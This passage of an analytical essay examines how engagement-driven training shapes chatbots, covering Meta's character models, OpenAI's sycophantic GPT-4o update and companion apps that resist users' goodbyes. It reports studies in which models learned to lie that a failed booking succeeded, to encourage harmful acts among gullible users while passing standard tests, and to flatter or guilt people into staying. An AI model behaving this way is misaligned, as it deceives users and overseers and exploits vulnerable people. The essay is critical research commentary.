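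The best candidates become training examples if they score high enough, so the chatbot itself changes, unlike Chai's. Then, in reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new replies and the annotator-based reward model scores them. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from a reference version in one round. Recent logs help at this stage too, as training on conversations with the latest model instead of earlier ones raised one measure of engagement by 10.6%.

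Although annotators supplied the main reward, they were judging how engaging a reply was, and Meta judged each new version by what users did. In a typical test, Meta sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, then compared the two over seven days. "Breadth" is the average share of days on which a person used the product. "Depth" is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all. Someone who sent 30 messages on Monday and 12 on Thursday would count as 2/7 towards breadth and 42 towards depth.

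The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, on conversations with the public and on Meta's internal ones.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, public | Preferred, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
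| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report positive results for seven of eight models, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Each measure rose in seven tests, but V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth, so six versions improved on both. Four of those six (V10, V11, V13 and V14) did so by more than the margin of error.

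Some of the changes were plainly good for users. In tests by staff and specialists, characters broke their creators' instructions in 26.6% of cases in V2 but only 5.8% in V8. Others are harder to judge, such as the unrequested pictures that characters began sending in V10 whenever the model predicted that an image would enrich the conversation. Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for that version's gain in breadth. Meta kept this small increase in autonomy after seeing engagement rise. People may well have enjoyed the pictures, but the paper contains no separate evidence that they wanted them.

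### The version that failed

V12, released in November 2024, was used no more often than V11 in its live test, and the people who did use it were less active. This happened even though, before the test, the reward model had scored V12's replies higher than V11's in 70.7% of comparisons on public conversations, the highest figure of any version.

Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, so the reward model's scores were no longer reliable. The same comparison on internal conversations favoured V12 only 43.7% of the time, which was a warning. Meta afterwards treated a wide gap between the two figures as a danger sign, along with any figure above 65%.

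Nie and colleagues say that later versions stayed within the 65% limit, but their results show V14 at 68.1% on public conversations, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 also exceeded 65% and did well. The gap better separates the failure from the successes. It was 27 points for V12, which failed, and 11 for V14, but one failure is weak evidence for any rule.

The reward model also went out of date quickly. Versions trained on earlier data predicted annotators' choices in the next batch of live chats with only 50% to 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A quirk in the chat logs can also grow during training without being rewarded. When the researchers hid emojis from the reward model, the average number in the chatbot's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot copied the style of the earlier messages in each conversation.

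Meta counted V12 as a failure because people used it less. If overfitting had produced a chatbot that people used more and later regretted using, Meta would have counted it as a success by the same test. The separate safety system uses classifiers to screen new characters, live messages and logged conversations, and human reviewers check characters whose classification is uncertain. A character that fails a required check cannot go public. New models must also pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. These checks can catch dangerous or forbidden content, but Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing.

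A week may also be too short to tell whether people will keep liking a change. In a four-week experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that the warm persona lost much of its early appeal. They conclude that the short-term preferences normally used in training overstate how much people will approve of such warmth later.

### What models learn from users' approval

Rewarding a model for users' approval can teach it to get that approval by harmful means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with a small, safety-trained Llama model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.

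In one setting, the simulated user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The user tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved when it encouraged them, which it began to do within a few rounds.

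Most real people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The targeting persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The change would barely affect an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed little or no difference.

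Two attempted repairs were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the resulting model no longer lied but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

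Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would approve of, so the experiment does not measure how many real people would reward manipulation. It shows what training can do if even a few would. Using simulated users is not in itself far-fetched, since *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of research that trains language models this way.

Meta then tried training on the approval of real users. Users give a heart to about one in a thousand replies from its Meta AI assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety when training the chatbot.

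In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the chatbot with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them, up from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a weaker reward received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The replies became more cheerful, but the share containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes repeated it to people who were still talking. People often give a heart as they leave, so the reward model had come to associate hearts with farewells. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

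This is the opposite of the manipulative farewells that some companion apps use to delay a user's departure. Chai's labels rewarded replies that users answered, whereas Meta's hearts rewarded replies that sounded like the end of a pleasant chat. Neither company measured satisfaction directly, and each kind of label has its own typical fault. Han and colleagues found much milder faults than those in the simulations. However, they broke down their results by type of conversation, not by type of user, so they could have missed a change that affected only a few vulnerable users.

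Training can also lead chatbots to end their replies with an offer to continue, as many now do. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls these offers "engagement bait" and counts them in a small Llama model before and after reinforcement learning. The share of replies that ended with one rose by about 18 percentage points, and by 23 points in a version that reasoned before answering. This was a research experiment with no subscribers to retain, so the presence of such offers is weak evidence that a company set out to prolong conversations.

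In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could distort a person's view of reality, or if the person hands over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate theories of persecution. In others, people asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, and a few came back to say that "it wasn't me". Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential.

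In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, so replacing users' ratings with a better-designed reward doesn't fully solve the problem. Only some people rate replies, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that many may sincerely want to defer to an AI. Still, their results make it more plausible that some users reward replies that may harm them, which is the central assumption of the simulations.

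Conversation length has a similar weakness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Chai's method would have labelled many such replies as successes. It is unclear whether these messages cause longer conversations, because people who are already absorbed may both invite them and stay longer. The study's heavy users are also not typical.

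### When engagement may be the benefit

Irvine and colleagues defend their choice of measure by arguing that a social chatbot doesn't have a task such as booking a flight or writing a report, so what matters most is how engaging and entertaining it is. They expect captivated users to talk for longer and come back. Few readers complain that a novel was hard to put down. Similarly, someone who opens an app to argue with a pirate character wants a vivid persona, and a plainer design would not serve that person as well.

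Some evidence supports this defence. Chai kept more users when it avoided replies that people rejected, and Meta's engagement rose while its characters became better at following instructions. V12 is also reassuring in one way, because it had only learned to score well on the reward model and did not fool users for even a week.

People can want to return to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, as the warm chatbot's appeal faded, people felt less understood by it but sadder when conversations ended. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Both appeal and attachment were highest for a moderately warm chatbot, so a company that adjusted warmth only to please people would probably also make them attached.

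These results mean that return visits alone are poor evidence of enjoyment. They do not refute the defence, however, because the warm chatbot kept a slight advantage to the end, and people do not expect a detective series to improve their psychosocial health.

The defence also covers fewer conversations than it might seem to. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used a general-purpose assistant, and only about one in twenty had used a product designed for companionship. People also use entertainment apps for more than entertainment. Nie and colleagues describe Meta's characters as serving entertainment, social connection and wellbeing. When Han and colleagues trained the Meta AI assistant to earn hearts, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support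 and casual chat. The reward for hearts did not distinguish role-play, where users want an absorbing reply, from questions such as whether to leave a partner, where they need a sound one.

A company that relies on the entertainment defence could test it by asking a random sample of users, a day or a month later, whether they were glad they had spent the time. It could then compare versions of its chatbot on users' answers as well as on the number of messages they send. Chai already asked for ratings on 5% of replies, so such a survey need not cost much. But 84% of those ratings were the top mark, which makes it hard to tell a good version from a better one, and people gave them mid-chat, before they could know how they would feel the next day.

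## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and what followed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The episode is the best documented case of a company trusting its usage figures over the staff who judge a chatbot's character. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation of the episode, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

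### How the update reached the public

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. To update it, engineers built many versions with slightly different training, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning version was known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI had begun tracking such figures only in early 2023. Turley recalled that some colleagues at that time didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

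Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A team member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

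OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company weighed good test results against testers' subjective doubts, that it launched because the trial users liked the model, and that this was "the wrong call". The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's checks before launch did not measure sycophancy, so the objectors had no figure to set against the A/B test. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

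Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI's own explanation involves several changes in the update, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some conversations, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. It called this an early assessment, so the ratings were probably a cause but may not have been the only one.

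The reason trial users liked a version that the public soon mocked is less clear. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy one flattering reply but find the fiftieth irritating, much as participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment lost some of their early enthusiasm for a warm chatbot. Or the critics may not have been typical users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither they nor OpenAI show that the average user had stopped liking HH.

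OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began a full rollback to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But GG was sycophantic too. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. After HH's release, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

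OpenAI's desire for return visits therefore helps explain why it released HH, but not why a sycophantic model remained the default afterwards. The company wanted the model's skills, which came with its persona, so a user who needed help with algebra got the flattery as well.

OpenAI promised to let problems with personality, honesty and reliability block future launches even when A/B tests looked good. A company might make this promise because it had honestly misjudged what its users wanted, or because it had been publicly embarrassed. A milder kind of flattery might not have caused that embarrassment.

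### What OpenAI knew about its heaviest users

In late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out two studies of people's emotional use of ChatGPT. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as pet names or requests for emotional support. A survey of users received 4,076 responses. Part of the study followed about 6,000 heavy users, each of whom had been among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, by messages sent, on at least one day. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs. For a small number, a given sign appeared in more than half of their conversations.

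As in Williams and colleagues' simulations, an average over all users could hide a change that affected only those few. Counting daily returns also fails to distinguish someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe from someone who talks to it for six hours.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

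People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and used it more compulsively. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for people's initial scores.

Voice had mixed effects in the trial, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it made no difference. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. This advantage faded with heavier use. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than those who typed.

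The engaging voice was the trial's closest equivalent to a warm persona, and people used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. A comparison at equal use leaves out any harm from this extra time, which is the harm one would most expect from an engaging design. However, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes over the four weeks than the neutral voice or text.

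The link between heavy use and poor outcomes is harder to interpret, because the researchers assigned the version but people chose how long to use it. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more. Losing a job halfway through the month could lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to see friends less. Phang and colleagues found weak evidence of the first pattern, as people who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Longer use was more strongly correlated with a decline in socialising, at −0.217, but this accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people.

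The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less during the month, and the holiday season could explain both changes. Phang and colleagues add that most of the 2,539 people recruited did not finish, and those who did may have been unusual.

In these results, the people who used ChatGPT most were not visibly better off, which is a warning to a company that treats use as a sign of benefit. The results don't show that heavy use harms people. OpenAI had this evidence about a month before it released HH, and later acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for deciding on a launch.

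Both studies came before HH, so they cannot measure its effects. The evidence of serious harm in 2025 comes from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Such cases cannot show how common the problem is, or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Altman concluded that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the reporters that this might understate the risk, since by some estimates 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

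### The reaction to GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

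Some users complained that the safer model was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

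By November 2025, OpenAI's customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and the company later added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

With these options in place, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand because only paying subscribers could select a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out. If, for illustration, one user in twenty had that option, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to choose. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people. Still, most subscribers had moved to the newer models without being forced to, so only a minority of them were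 attached to GPT-4o in particular.

The minority felt strongly, and some tried to recreate GPT-4o before it disappeared, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal, according to ITPro, but OpenAI announced the date only 15 days ahead. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

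Besides complaints from users, OpenAI faced competitive pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions.

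Staff could meet a 5% target without making a chatbot flattering, for example through faster answers or better search. But Turley had linked weak use to a lack of connection, which made a friendlier persona an obvious way to increase use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. That description suggests broad ambitions, but it is weak evidence about any particular design choice.

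Competition may have encouraged excess agency here instead of limiting it. Users can leave a chatbot that annoys them, and the revolt against HH was a strong signal to OpenAI. But they may also leave a chatbot that feels cold, even if it is good for them. A rival with a warmer product gains when they do, whether or not they end up better off.

### Return visits as a sign of usefulness

OpenAI says that it seeks "healthy engagement", an idea it set out most fully in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, for instance when an agent books a doctor's appointment while the user is elsewhere. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI still tracks whether people return each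 day, week or month, because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The company argued that its interests match its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will stay subscribed long term.

Return visits are a better measure of usefulness than session length, which a company can raise by giving slow or incomplete answers. In Chai's tests, avoiding replies that people rejected increased return visits more than prolonging conversations did. Someone who returns to ChatGPT every day for help with a spreadsheet probably finds it useful.

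Yet HH did well on return visits, and OpenAI decided within days that its behaviour was unacceptable. A user who returns expects something from the product, which could be a corrected formula or another compliment. OpenAI would need other evidence to tell which, such as whether the task succeeded. After HH, it said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. That is the right remedy, provided that a poor score on the new measures can stop a release even when it scores well on return visits.

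OpenAI has since put more of these aims in writing. In March, its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described a commitment that its models should benefit the user and not pursue revenue or time on the site that does the user no good. In October it reorganised the Spec around five values, which its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces as a basis for good judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. One is human agency, which here means people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) puts it. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

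The Spec sets a standard for how a model should behave, but it does not determine which metrics OpenAI uses to choose between two candidate models. An earlier version already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH. A written rule would have changed the outcome in April 2025 only if someone had tested HH against it and had the authority to stop the launch.

### The users who wanted the persona

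The new Spec is also relevant to the people who wanted GPT-4o back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns models against optimising for "immediate approval". It also warns them against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which would replace the user's judgment with the model's. In the Spec's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

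A company faces the same difficulty when it designs a persona. GPT-4o's admirers had tried the plainer product and said it served them worse, and many were paying for the choice. By the test of excess agency, that is evidence that the persona was part of what they needed. Someone who uses a chatbot to develop a story may well work better with an enthusiastic one. Dismissing all of GPT-4o's admirers as victims of a manipulative design would be the mistake the Spec warns against.

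Users' distress at losing GPT-4o is weaker evidence, since Kirk and colleagues found that people can miss a chatbot they have come to enjoy less. The complaints about coldness don't show whether people missed GPT-4o's warmth or its tendency to agree with them, because GPT-5 reduced both at once.

Selectable personalities at least let people who want warmth have it without imposing it on everyone. If the default is plain, this is close to a minimal-agency design. But it does less to protect people who choose a persona that is bad for them. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who saw the chatbot as a friend tended to depend on it more and socialise less. People like them seem especially likely to pick the friendly setting.

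It therefore matters whether that setting changes only the tone. A friendly chatbot can still tell someone that a soggy cereal cafe is a bad idea. To learn what GPT-4o's admirers valued, OpenAI could offer a random half of them a version that was just as warm but more willing to disagree, then ask both groups some weeks later how the advice turned out.

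## Companion apps: messages that delay leaving, and the failure of Character.AI

A character that acts hurt when its user says goodbye is hard to defend, even in a companion app, where users come for the persona. The user has just said plainly what they want, which people seldom do with software, and the character could respect that with a friendly "take care." If it keeps the user talking instead, the extra minutes are poor evidence of what the user wanted.

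De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied such moments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or simply close the app. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and in about 12% each of conversations with Flourish, a wellness app, and with a companion from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations, though longer conversations also have more places where such an expression could appear. A reply meant to keep users from leaving after they say goodbye therefore misses most departures, but it probably reaches the heaviest users most often.

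### How six apps answered a goodbye

The researchers audited six popular apps by having OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers separately judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads | Sold paid extras | How the researchers reached it |
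|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes | Popular characters in the app |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes | Popular characters in the app |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes | A new profile each time |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes | Popular characters in the app |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes | Programming interface |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No | Programming interface |

In about a third of the manipulative replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that it would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). It refused to let the user go in 13%, for instance by grabbing an arm, and in a few it carried on as if the user had said nothing. Some replies used more than one tactic.

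The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 43%, which doesn't match these results. The average is 37.4% for the five apps that produced any manipulative replies and 31% for all six. The abstract also describes the goodbyes as real, but the researchers supplied them, and a language model wrote the rest of the user's messages.

Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. De Freitas and colleagues expected its app to produce no manipulative farewells, and they take the result as support for the view that a company's aims shape how its app behaves. The result does show that a company can build a companion that lets people leave. But Flourish offers a single supportive character, while PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI offer millions, many written by users. A user who picks a possessive vampire may expect it to grab their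 arm when they say goodbye. With only one wellness app for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of the company's aims from the effect of the character.

The commercial apps' rates don't closely match their sources of income either. Chai and PolyBuzz both showed ads and sold extras, but Chai's rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. The two apps with the lowest rates were also the only two that the researchers accessed through a programming interface, so people using the ordinary versions may get different responses.

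### What the replies did to people

The researchers next tested the replies on people. They recruited 1,161 participants online, paid them $3 each and had them talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three ready-made goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or with one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could leave at once by clicking a prominent button, or chat for up to ten more minutes.

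After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages, so most left without replying. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective was a curiosity hook, in which Jessie said it had one more thing to say before the user left. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages.

According to the abstract, such replies boost engagement "by up to 14×". Messages rose from 0.23 to 3.60, which is almost 16 times as many. The 14 seems to count only the increase of 3.37 messages, divided by the base of 0.23, and the paper's multiples for time and words work the same way. Either multiple sounds dramatic because the base is so small. The hook added 82 seconds and between three and four messages.

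Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Across the manipulative replies, anger helped explain why people wrote more, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back. Three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Around 43% were polite about it, and when Jessie pleaded, one reassured it that it had been "more than enough". Everyone who answered the hook showed curiosity, often by asking what Jessie wanted to say.

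A second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population, compared the hook with a polite farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both durations, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

Curiosity seems to explain less of the effect than De Freitas and colleagues suggest. In the second experiment, it accounted for 6 or 7 of the extra seconds and 0.3 or fewer of the extra messages, and it had no reliable link with the number of words. If the hook added as much time as in the first experiment, reported curiosity explains less than a tenth of that time. Politeness may explain much of the rest, since people usually wait when they hear that someone has one more thing to say.

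The participants said goodbye only because the experiment told them to, and they had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes. Payment may have made them more willing to play along, or more eager to finish, since nobody had told them that staying longer would earn a bonus. Someone who has talked to the same character for months might find it much harder to leave, or might equally have learned to ignore the pleading.

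### What the replies may cost a company

After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where people called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". This led the researchers to ask whether such replies might hurt a company more than they help it. They showed 1,137 other people a short exchange on a fictional app, with either a neutral reply or one of the same five manipulative replies. These people rated, on 100-point scales, how likely they would be to stop using the app, how likely they would be to speak badly of it, and how liable the company should be.

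The table puts these ratings beside the results of the first experiment with Jessie.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit | Bad word of mouth | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Curiosity hook | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
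| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| Character claims to need the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

People strongly disliked the replies in which the character grabbed the user's arm or begged, and these replies made them more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. A company that tracked complaints would have good reason to remove both, and the begging reply kept users only 26 seconds longer.

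The hook kept people longest, yet none of its ratings differed reliably from those of the neutral reply. People did recognise it as more manipulative, but they didn't hold that against the company. Competition may therefore remove the crude tactics but not the hook. A company that used it would gain more than a minute of use and, unlike the firm in the illustrative model, would bear almost none of its users' loss.

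However, these people judged a single exchange that they had only read. A hook that is harmless once may become tiresome if repeated every night, especially if the "one more thing" is never worth hearing. In Chai's own tests, the replies that prolonged conversations most were not the ones that brought the most people back. Finding out whether the hook drives customers away would require a trial that followed real users for weeks.

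### Where the messages come from

None of these studies shows that a company wrote such replies on purpose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training for some other goal, or a side effect of fine-tuning. They also leave open whether designers know how common the replies are.

Training on engagement is one possible source of these messages. Under the labels Chai described in 2023, a polite goodbye that ended the conversation would get a 0, and the curiosity hook would usually get a 1. Over many rounds, a chatbot trained this way should learn to use such hooks when users try to leave. However, Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, which counts against this explanation, though its methods may have changed since 2023.

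Manipulative farewells may also come from fiction. Language models learn from stories in which lovers beg each other to stay, and the people who write characters for these apps often want drama. If this is the source, the characters would produce such farewells whether or not the company gains from them.

A company could test whether engagement training causes these messages by sending the same goodbyes to its model before and after that training, with the same characters. The result would help determine how much to blame the company, but it would make little difference to a user trying to leave. Once a company has seen an audit like this one, whether it keeps the messages matters more than where they came from.

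### Taking a character away

A company that decides its companion's persona has gone too far can't always scale it back without distressing users. In 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companion, and users reported reactions resembling grief, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. The companion was still available, but these users had lost an important part of the relationship.

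The episode resembles the protests over GPT-4o, and here too users' distress is clearer evidence of attachment than of benefit. It also shows that the test of excess agency depends on when it is applied. Before launch, a company can compare a persona with a plainer one and choose freely. After people have spent a year with a character, switching to the plainer version takes away something a new user would not miss. Abruptly withdrawing a persona may therefore be harmful even if it was excessive when introduced. This gives companies reason to be cautious about adding a persona and to give notice before removing one.

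Under pressure from regulators and after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025, and over several months it removed their access altogether. It later settled some of the lawsuits. The company had less time and money to adjust to the change than its popularity suggested.

### Character.AI's use and income

Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, let people talk to characters that other users had written. In 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm a16z put in $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The app had 20 million monthly users by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and earned most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription.

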